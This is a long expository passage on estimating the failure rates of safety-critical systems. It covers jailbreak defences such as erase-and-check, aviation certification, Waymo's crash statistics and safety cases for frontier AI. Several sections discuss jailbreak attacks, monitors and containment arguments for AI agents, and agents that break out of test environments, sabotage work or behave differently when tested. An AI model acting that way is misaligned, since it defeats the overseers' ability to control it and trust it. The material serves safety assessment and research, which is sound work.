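There is no natural measure of a small change to a sentence, since adding "not" can reverse its meaning. One way around this is to limit what the attacker may add. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter called erase-and-check, for attackers who append a string of nonsense words to a harmful request. The filter deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20, and runs a safety classifier on every shortened version. If the classifier flags any version, the system refuses. When the attacker's addition is within the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter must catch the attack if the classifier catches the original request. With Llama 2 as the classifier, the filter provably caught 92% of harmful requests followed by up to 20 added tokens. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests.

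Statistical certificates cover a wider range of prompts but guarantee less. The tester first defines a probability distribution over prompts, for instance a set of sensitive questions combined with randomly mixed pieces of known jailbreaks. The program then samples prompts, a judge marks the answers, and a standard formula turns the count of failures into a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability over the whole distribution. If none of n answers fails, the upper end of the interval is

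1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Published certificates of this kind have typically used a few dozen to a few hundred prompts each. Fifty clean answers give an upper bound of 7% on the failure rate, and 250 give 1.5%. (The rule of three gives slightly lower figures because it uses a one-sided bound.) Even a bound of 1.5% would allow an alarming rate of catastrophic failure, so these certificates are much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If 42 of 50 sampled conversations end in a harmful answer, the lower bound on the failure rate is 71%. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues certified multi-turn conversations in 2025 and reported a lower bound of up to 70% for the worst model they tested.

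These certificates are the confidence intervals from earlier sections under another name, and they depend on the judge in the same way. Their merit is that the distribution of prompts is explicit, so another team can reproduce the result and argue about whether that distribution is the right one. The bound holds only for prompts drawn at random from it, so it does not cover an attacker who picks the worst one.

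### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful AI should aim for guarantees about effects in the world. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

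In the earlier chemical plant example, the world model would be equations for how temperature and pressure respond to the valves, and the specification might be that the pressure never exceeds a limit. The verifier would check the controller or, more practically, each plan before the plant carries it out. Checking plans avoids having to prove anything about a huge neural network. An untrusted model can propose a plan together with a proof, and a small program that people understand can check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding it.

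Andrew Dickson argued against high hopes for formal verification in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so it protects people only to the extent that those symbols accurately describe the world. For the threats that worry AI researchers, the description would have to be extremely accurate. Proving that a new molecule can't harm anyone, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body. Much of the data needed for that model doesn't exist, and a better theorem prover wouldn't supply it.

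Supporters reply that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of exact. It can allow for every pressure within 5% of the prediction, for example, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup controller if the measured pressure leaves that range. This is a good answer for a plant, a power grid or a vehicle on a closed track. It is much weaker for an agent that talks to people, since nobody has a pessimistic model of human behaviour that still allows the agent to do anything useful. Yudkowsky's point about searches also applies, because a capable system that looks for the best plan the specification permits will tend to find whatever the writers forgot to rule out.

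There is also a competitive problem, because guarantees cost money and performance, and they cover only the systems whose owners want them.

Since 2024, ARIA, a British government research agency, has set up a £59 million programme on the idea, led by Dalrymple. Writing and checking proofs has also become much easier. Sun and colleagues, for instance, used an automated tool to translate all the theorems in their smoothing paper into Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. That nearly eliminates the risk of a mistake in the argument. World models and specifications have advanced less, and nobody has produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose agent on the open internet.

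### How a proof enters a failure-rate claim

An engineer who has proved something about a program doesn't usually conclude that it fails once in 10⁹ hours. The natural conclusion is that it probably never fails in the way the proof excludes. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, make that a probability. Let θ be the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it handles every possible demand correctly. Then

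P(no failure in T uses) = θ + (1 − θ) × P(no failure in T uses, if the program is faulty)

The second term can't be negative, so the chance of surviving is at least θ however large T is. The chance of ever failing is therefore at most 1 − θ, the chance that the program is imperfect.

This matters most for systems with a lot of exposure. Bertolino and Strigini calculate the chance of a whole service life without a failure for three kinds of system. The last column adds what 90% confidence in perfection would guarantee:

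| System | Uses in its lifetime | Failure rate 10⁻⁷ per use | Failure rate 10⁻⁹ per use | 90% confidence in perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | 99.9994% | Almost 100% | At least 90% |
| Critical system in one type of airliner | 3.6 million | 70% | 99.6% | At least 90% |
| Critical system in one model of car | 3 billion | Practically zero | 5% | At least 90% |

A modest failure rate is enough for the reactor, and perfection adds nothing. For the car, a failure is nearly certain even at a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but modest confidence that the system is perfect gives good odds of avoiding one.

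Tests without a failure can add surprisingly little to the belief that a program is perfect. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) considers an assessor who starts 90% sure that a program is perfect, gives a 5% chance to a failure probability of one in 1,000 or more, and gives the remaining 5% to smaller failure probabilities. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can be only 94.7% sure of perfection in the worst case. No number of further tests raises that figure, because a program with a minute failure rate would also have passed them all. If the assessor accepts a smooth spread of belief over the possible failure rates, the figure rises to 99.9%. Zhao and colleagues call such results potentially useful but don't claim that the starting numbers are realistic.

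So the confidence has to come mostly from simplicity and proof. Bertolino and Strigini think 90% is plausible for a program that compares one sensor reading with a threshold, or for a claim limited to one kind of failure that a formal proof excludes. Outside such cases, they say, even moderate trust in perfection is very difficult to obtain. They also warn that θ does not measure how bad an imperfect program would be. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

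### Putting a simple guard behind a complicated model

Perfection also helps with the problem of shared failures. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for two channels, where A is an ordinary, complicated system and B is simple enough to be perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on the demand) × P(B is imperfect)

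Engineers can multiply these two probabilities, unlike two failure rates, because B's imperfection is a fact about B, settled before any demand arrives, so a hard demand doesn't make it more likely. The bound assumes the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. (It also treats both probabilities as known, and an assessor who is unsure of them has to be more cautious.)

In the earlier example of one catastrophe per century, the model failed on ten dangerous opportunities a year. Suppose a simple guard replaces the monitor, and its designers are 99% sure it is perfect. In the worst case, an imperfect guard would let through all ten failures a year, or a thousand per century. Given the 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, that averages to ten catastrophes per century, ten times what society would tolerate. Yet the chance of any catastrophe in a century is at most 1%, compared with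 63% for a system that exactly meets the tolerable rate. A regulator who looked only at the average would choose the system far more likely to cause a catastrophe. The guard's worst case is still worse, so its owner should plan to shut the system down after the first failure.

### Specifying "no catastrophe"

All of this depends on "perfect" meaning that the program meets people's actual requirements. Bertolino and Strigini insist on this, since a program can satisfy its formal specification and still do harm. A guarantee that an AI system will cause no catastrophe can fail if the specification omits some kind of catastrophe, the world model is wrong in a way that matters, or the proof or its implementation contains a mistake. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most the sum of the chances of these three errors. If an assessor puts them at 10%, 5% and 0.1%, the upper bound is 15.1%,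 and a flawless verifier would lower it to 15%.

These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the first one. Bertolino and Strigini would estimate confidence in perfection from a record of how many similar programs earlier developers had proved and how many of those turned out to be faulty. No such record exists for specifications of "no catastrophe". An assessor could list known dangers, such as synthesising a nerve agent or disabling a power grid, but the list would be little help with dangers that people haven't imagined. A capable system would also not run into gaps in the specification at random. Confidence well above 50% for an open-ended agent would therefore seem to depend more on the assessor's temperament than on evidence.

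Proofs of narrow specifications have an encouraging record. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported in 2011 that random testing had found bugs in every compiler they tried (a compiler translates a program into machine instructions). But in the CompCert compiler, whose central part has a machine-checked proof, about six years of computing time turned up no bugs in that part. Fonseca and colleagues reported less reassuring results in 2017. They found 16 bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, caused by false assumptions, mostly at the points where proved code met unproved code.

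For AI agents, the useful specifications are about permissions. For example, an agent might be barred from overwriting a certain backup, sending money to an account that isn't on a list, or connecting to any machine outside its test environment. These rules involve only files, accounts and addresses, so engineers can state them exactly and sometimes prove that the software enforcing them is correct, without understanding the model. An agent can still do harm within its permissions, since one that is allowed to send email can deceive someone. But if proved limits removed nine-tenths of the dangerous opportunities in the century example, and the model were no more likely to fail on the rest, the expected number of catastrophes would fall tenfold, even if nobody had measured the model's failure rate.

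## Safety decisions when the failure rate cannot be measured

Regulators often have to approve a system before anyone can measure how often it fails. A proof may cover one part of the system, and tests may put an upper bound on its failure rate, but that bound is usually far above the target. Aviation regulators therefore check how carefully the developer wrote the software. Driverless car companies combine analysis before launch with miles on the road. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write structured arguments that their systems are safe enough.

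### Aircraft software and the rigour of its development

Because the 10⁻⁹ target excludes software faults, a manufacturer calculates failure rates for pumps, sensors and computers but enters no number for mistakes in the code. Instead, each program gets an assurance level that depends on the worst effect its failure could have. The levels come from an industry standard, DO-178C, which American and European regulators both accept:

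| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

A typical objective is that every piece of code can be traced to a written requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check much of the work. Level A has the strictest testing rule. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Testers must show that changing the altitude alone can switch the warning on or off, and that changing the gear alone can too.

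None of these objectives produces a failure rate. Two programs could meet all 71 even if one never fails and the other fails once in 100,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the position of the previous version of the standard as being that a very low failure probability is required, that nobody can prove it has been achieved, and that some other, insufficient method will be used instead. Some readers called this a caricature. The same problem affects the general standard, IEC 61508. Its users still disagree about how dependable a system is likely to be if its developers followed the recommended practices, and there is little hard evidence of how much the practices help.

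Littlewood and Strigini describe two opposite reactions to this criticism. Some experienced engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think using them wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ and conclude that the regulators were right not to require a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probabilities. They also think an argument is useful if it reveals that the grounds for confidence are weak.

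The best defence of the aviation approach is its record. Airliners have flown on software for decades, and most of the faults that investigators find in it are in the requirements, not in code that fails to meet them. This fits the idea that rigour is evidence that a program may contain no faults of a certain kind, but it also shows that rigour stops helping when the requirements themselves are wrong.

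An assurance level depends on a prediction of what a failure could do, and for the Boeing 737 MAX that prediction was wrong. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing's analysts had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because they assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software had followed its specification, so more careful coding would not have prevented them.

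### Neural networks in aircraft

Neural networks fit this scheme badly. The program that runs a network is a short list of multiplications and additions, and a single input may execute every line. Engineers could therefore achieve full code coverage and learn almost nothing about what the network does. They also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

Delseny and colleagues list three errors that learning introduces, in addition to ordinary bugs. The type of network may be unable to represent the right answer closely enough. The training data are only a sample, so even the network that fits them best may be wrong on other inputs. Training may also stop at a network that is worse than the best available one. A certification engineer would want a limit on the combined error, which in practice means a limit on how much worse the network does on new inputs than in tests. The group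 considers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. This is a sensible first step, but it excludes reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train today's AI agents.

European guidance is further along than American guidance. In November 2025 the European aviation regulator, EASA, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal built on earlier concept papers on "learning assurance". A developer would have to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data cover them, and justify the claim that its performance carries over to new data. The guidance concentrates on AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

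The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap separates models that are fixed before they enter service from models that keep learning, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. European and North American engineers have been drafting a joint industry standard for machine learning. At the start of 2026, neither the FAA nor its European counterpart had a finished general method for approving a neural network whose failure could crash an airliner.

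Learning assurance moves the rigour from the code to the data and the training process. Littlewood and Strigini's criticism applies more strongly here, because a network that classifies images almost certainly makes some mistakes, while a carefully written program of a few hundred lines may well be free of faults. Good training practice is then at best evidence that the failure rate is low, and someone still has to estimate how low.

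### How many miles a driverless car would need

The safety of driverless cars can be assessed statistically because crashes are common enough to count. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

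Showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile takes the fewest miles if no deaths occur during testing. By the rule of three, that minimum is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real cars will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate a failure rate to within 20%. The number of failures needed is

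(1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96

where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Finally, they worked out how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
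| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If autonomous cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing this from deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. The human death rate used for comparison also changes. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and recommended pilot studies, other forms of testing, and rules that regulators revise as they learn.

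### What Waymo's record now shows

Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. The project became Waymo, which reports driving 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but just short of the smallest figure for deaths.

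Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, weighted by where its cars drive. The crash counts below follow from the differences and percentages that it publishes:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 183 | About 1,024 |
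| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | About 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | About 58 |

Chance can't explain any of these differences. Even in the last row, the 95% confidence interval for three crashes is roughly 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58.

Each class of harm from Waymo's driverless cars became measurable only after they had driven enough miles. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles up to October 2023, against 2.80 for human drivers. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a record of none would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars had a lower rate of them.

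The same problem now affects the smaller categories. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The comparison is also inconclusive for some types of crash. Waymo had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, and the difference is not statistically significant.

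Deaths are the most important class of outcome still unresolved. Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if nobody had died, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national average. That comparison is loose because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer deaths per mile than the national average, about 580 million miles would give a nearly 90% chance of showing that they beat it. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles in March, and at the pace since then, the company would reach 580 million in under two years.

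Waymo did the analysis itself, though it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and publishes its data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and it leaves out snow because of where the cars operate. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes. Waymo adjusts the injury figure for this but not the other two figures. If people also under-report the crashes counted in those two, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

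The record also combines many versions of the software, a limitation that matters more for other AI systems. Engineers like Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after each change. Waymo calls its crash statistics retrospective and says it doesn't use them to decide whether a new version is "safe enough". It makes that decision before release, using acceptance criteria and a safety case. The crash record then provides a test of whether those decisions were sound on average.

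Counting by the mile also hides failures that affect many cars at once. Cars on the same software version can fail in the same way, and in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. If a faulty update could cause crashes across the whole fleet in a single day, the natural unit of exposure is a day of operation. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public for about 2,100 days, so even if no such day has occurred, the rule of three only gives an upper bound of about one such day in 700.

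### Extending exposure step by step

If testing can't establish a low death rate before launch, some confidence has to come from elsewhere. Strigini (2021) concludes from the RAND figures that evidence from before the cars start driving has to count, and that even then the task may be very hard. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a Bayesian way of counting such evidence for driverless cars. Under the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the death rate is at most 0.1 per 100 million miles needs about 75 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the cars match human drivers.

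Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask a more modest question: how much further can a system safely run, given how far it has run so far? They give a mathematical basis to the common practice of operating a few cars and then adding more if nothing goes wrong. At each stage, the assessor calculates a lower limit on the chance that the system gets through the next stretch without a failure, and the company expands only as far as that limit allows.

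A simplified version shows why this can work. Let θ be the assessor's probability that the car will never have the kind of failure in question. If it can have such failures, they occur at a constant rate that nobody knows. Let s be the chance that a car with that rate would have survived the first n miles. After n miles without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is

[θ + (1 − θ) × s^(1 + m/n)] / [θ + (1 − θ) × s]

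The assessor doesn't know s, so the cautious choice is the value that makes the result smallest. With θ = 90%, the results are:

| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles so far | 99.6% |
| The same as the miles so far | 97.4% |
| Nine times the miles so far | 92.9% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

An assessor with no prior evidence could give only even odds that the fleet would drive as many miles again without a failure. The results depend on m/n, the ratio of the miles planned next to the miles already driven, and not on the absolute number of miles, so a company can begin with a small fleet and keep each stage to a modest multiple of the miles before it.

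Waymo expands in roughly this way. In July 2026 it said that driverless service in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would start with employees only, and that its cars of a new model were driving with a specialist on board.

But staging does not prevent the first failure. In the example, there is up to a 10% chance that the car has the dangerous fault, and staging does not change that. It does make a fault with a high failure rate more likely to appear while ten cars are on the road instead of 10,000, which gives the company a chance to stop. This helps if the first failure is a crash that injures two people. However, a limited release reduces only the harms that grow with use. If the first failure could kill millions, the size of the fleet hardly matters, because a single copy of the system is enough to cause it.

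The method also assumes that each stage resembles the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case in which a vehicle moves from one operating area to another. After 200 clean test scenarios in the new area, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it only to about 89.9%, and further scenarios add very little. The ceiling comes from the assessor's initial assumptions, including how closely the two areas are related.

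The assessment also depends on what the company records at each stage. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre, and that can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to interpret it cautiously. The type of failure isn't always easy to establish. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to simulate what would have happened without the braking. The same problem arises whenever a monitor blocks an AI agent's action.

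Some vehicle-safety specialists object to bootstrapping that relies on incident-free miles alone, because other road users bear the risk if the initial guess is wrong. They would expand operation only as evidence accumulates for each part of the safety argument. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider some bootstrapping inevitable, since any safety claim made before operation has a non-negligible chance of being wrong. These positions seem compatible, because a company that had identified the assumptions behind its safety argument in advance would notice when one failed, possibly before anyone was hurt.

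### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator makes a claim, splits it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so a regulator can challenge any step.

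*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain in this way why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Develop" includes training, which matters because a model can do harm before release. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent on hacking tasks. Its case might rest on these claims:

- the agent can't reach any machine outside the test environment;
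- if it does, a monitor will notice and staff will stop it in time;
- if they don't, the agent still lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe.

Each claim can fail, so the case is stronger if the claims fail for different reasons. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have falsified the first claim. It also showed that a claim about one agent may not hold for a thousand agents that exchange messages.

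In 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe by what they rely on. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. A fourth kind of argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust. Testers can check inability fairly directly. If a model can't complete even the easy steps of designing a pathogen, they don't need to measure how often it would choose to design one. But each improvement in the model brings it closer to the point where the inability argument fails. An argument from trustworthiness would hold for longer, but the model may recognise that it is being tested, and its failures may be too rare for tests to find.

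Developers' public risk statements mostly avoid numbers. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing its most serious risks. The April 2025 version sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It describes severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches either level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. In autumn 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or otherwise contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

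One reader might take a risk rating of "very low" to mean 1%, and another might take it to mean one in a million. A 1% chance of a harm that kills thousands of people would be intolerable in almost any other industry, while a one-in-a-million chance might be acceptable. Anthropic's rating is still useful because its report gives the reasons for it, which outsiders can dispute.

A safety case can also make people overconfident. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in the air and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about a year earlier. The official review found that the safety case contained many errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They were writing to justify a conclusion they already held, and a company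 that wants to release a model on a fixed date has an incentive to do the same.

### Proposals for numerical thresholds

One remedy for vague ratings is to say how much risk is too much. Other industries do this. Guidance from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than one in 5,000 per year. That corresponds to 50/5,000, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. If regulators applied the same expected number to a single AI system, the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people would be

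0.01/1,000 = 10⁻⁵ per year

For an accident that kills a billion people, the limit would be 10⁻¹¹ per year. Many people would want an even lower limit, because a billion deaths in one event seem worse than the same number spread over many small accidents.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked AI companies for proof that the annual risk of losing control of their systems is no more than one in 100 million. That is a million times stricter than the earlier example of one catastrophe per century.

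In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared such risk thresholds with the capability thresholds that companies already use. They argued that risk thresholds are more principled, because harm is what people care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought that regulators, not companies, should eventually set the acceptable level of risk.

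The main objection is that nobody can produce an estimate good enough to compare with the threshold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on AI risk gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median among people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. Even the lower figure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, some 5,000 times Russell's limit. The two groups discussed the question for months, but their estimates did not move much closer together.

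A developer could also adjust its assumptions until its risk estimate fell below the threshold. In the century example, underestimating each of the three probabilities by a factor of three would understate the risk 27-fold. Another problem is that a threshold for each company would not limit the total risk from all companies. If 20 companies each posed a risk at the limit of one in 1,000 per year, the total would be about 2% per year.

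These objections count more against treating the number as a measurement than against asking for one. Somebody who writes 10⁻⁴ for a monitor's miss rate has to defend it, and a reviewer who knows that the monitor was tested on 500 cases can point out that so few cases can't support a claim below about 6 × 10⁻³. A reviewer can't check "very low" in this way. A reasonable rule would be to require the estimate, its range and its sources, and to base the decision on the pessimistic end of the range. Under that rule, a developer with no good evidence would usually fail to meet a strict threshold. People will disagree about whether that is the purpose of the rule or a fatal flaw in it.

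### Claims about an event that must not happen once

Of the three approaches, the driverless-car method is the best at establishing a failure rate but the least suitable here, because it relies on data from crashes, and the catastrophes in question have never happened and must never be allowed to. Near misses can help, since an agent that breaks out of a test environment provides evidence about one step toward a disaster. But a record with no failures gives only the bounds already described, which are many orders of magnitude too weak.

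The aviation method can support claims about events that have never happened, but only for programs with precise specifications and code that people can read. Aviation also changes its designs gradually and investigates every accident, so confidence in a new aircraft depends heavily on lessons from earlier crashes. A new kind of AI system has no precise specification and no comparable history of gradual design changes and accident investigations.

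That leaves the safety case, which can combine proofs, tests and limits on access, and does not need a past failure. Its weakness is that the argument may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that expensive analyses which claim to show that accidents are as improbable as required are very often mistaken, even without bad faith. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described the consequence for catastrophic risks in 2010. The probability of a catastrophe is

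P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a safety case concludes that the risk is 10⁻⁹, but there is a one in 100 chance that the case contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. Refining the safety case's calculation would barely change the total risk. Independent reviewers would help much more because they might find the flaw.

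The nearest historical precedent is the Manhattan Project, when physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction that would burn the entire atmosphere. They couldn't run a trial, so they compared the energy fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. A 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that the losses were always larger. The argument was strong because it relied on a physical limit and made worst-case assumptions about the bomb.

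Eight years later, American physicists underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. They expected about six megatons and got fifteen. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The two calculations came from the same field within a decade of each other, and before the tests it would have been hard to say which one contained the mistake.

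The strongest safety case for an AI system would be an argument, like the atmospheric calculation, that the system cannot cause the catastrophe whatever it tries to do, for instance because it has no access to the necessary machines. Proofs about permissions can support such a claim for narrow systems. A case for an agent with broad access has to rely on how the agent will behave, and an honest estimate of the chance that this argument is wrong would seldom be below a few per cent. Littlewood and Strigini describe three choices when no one can demonstrate that a system meets its requirement. People can leave the system out of service, use it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement and defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk.
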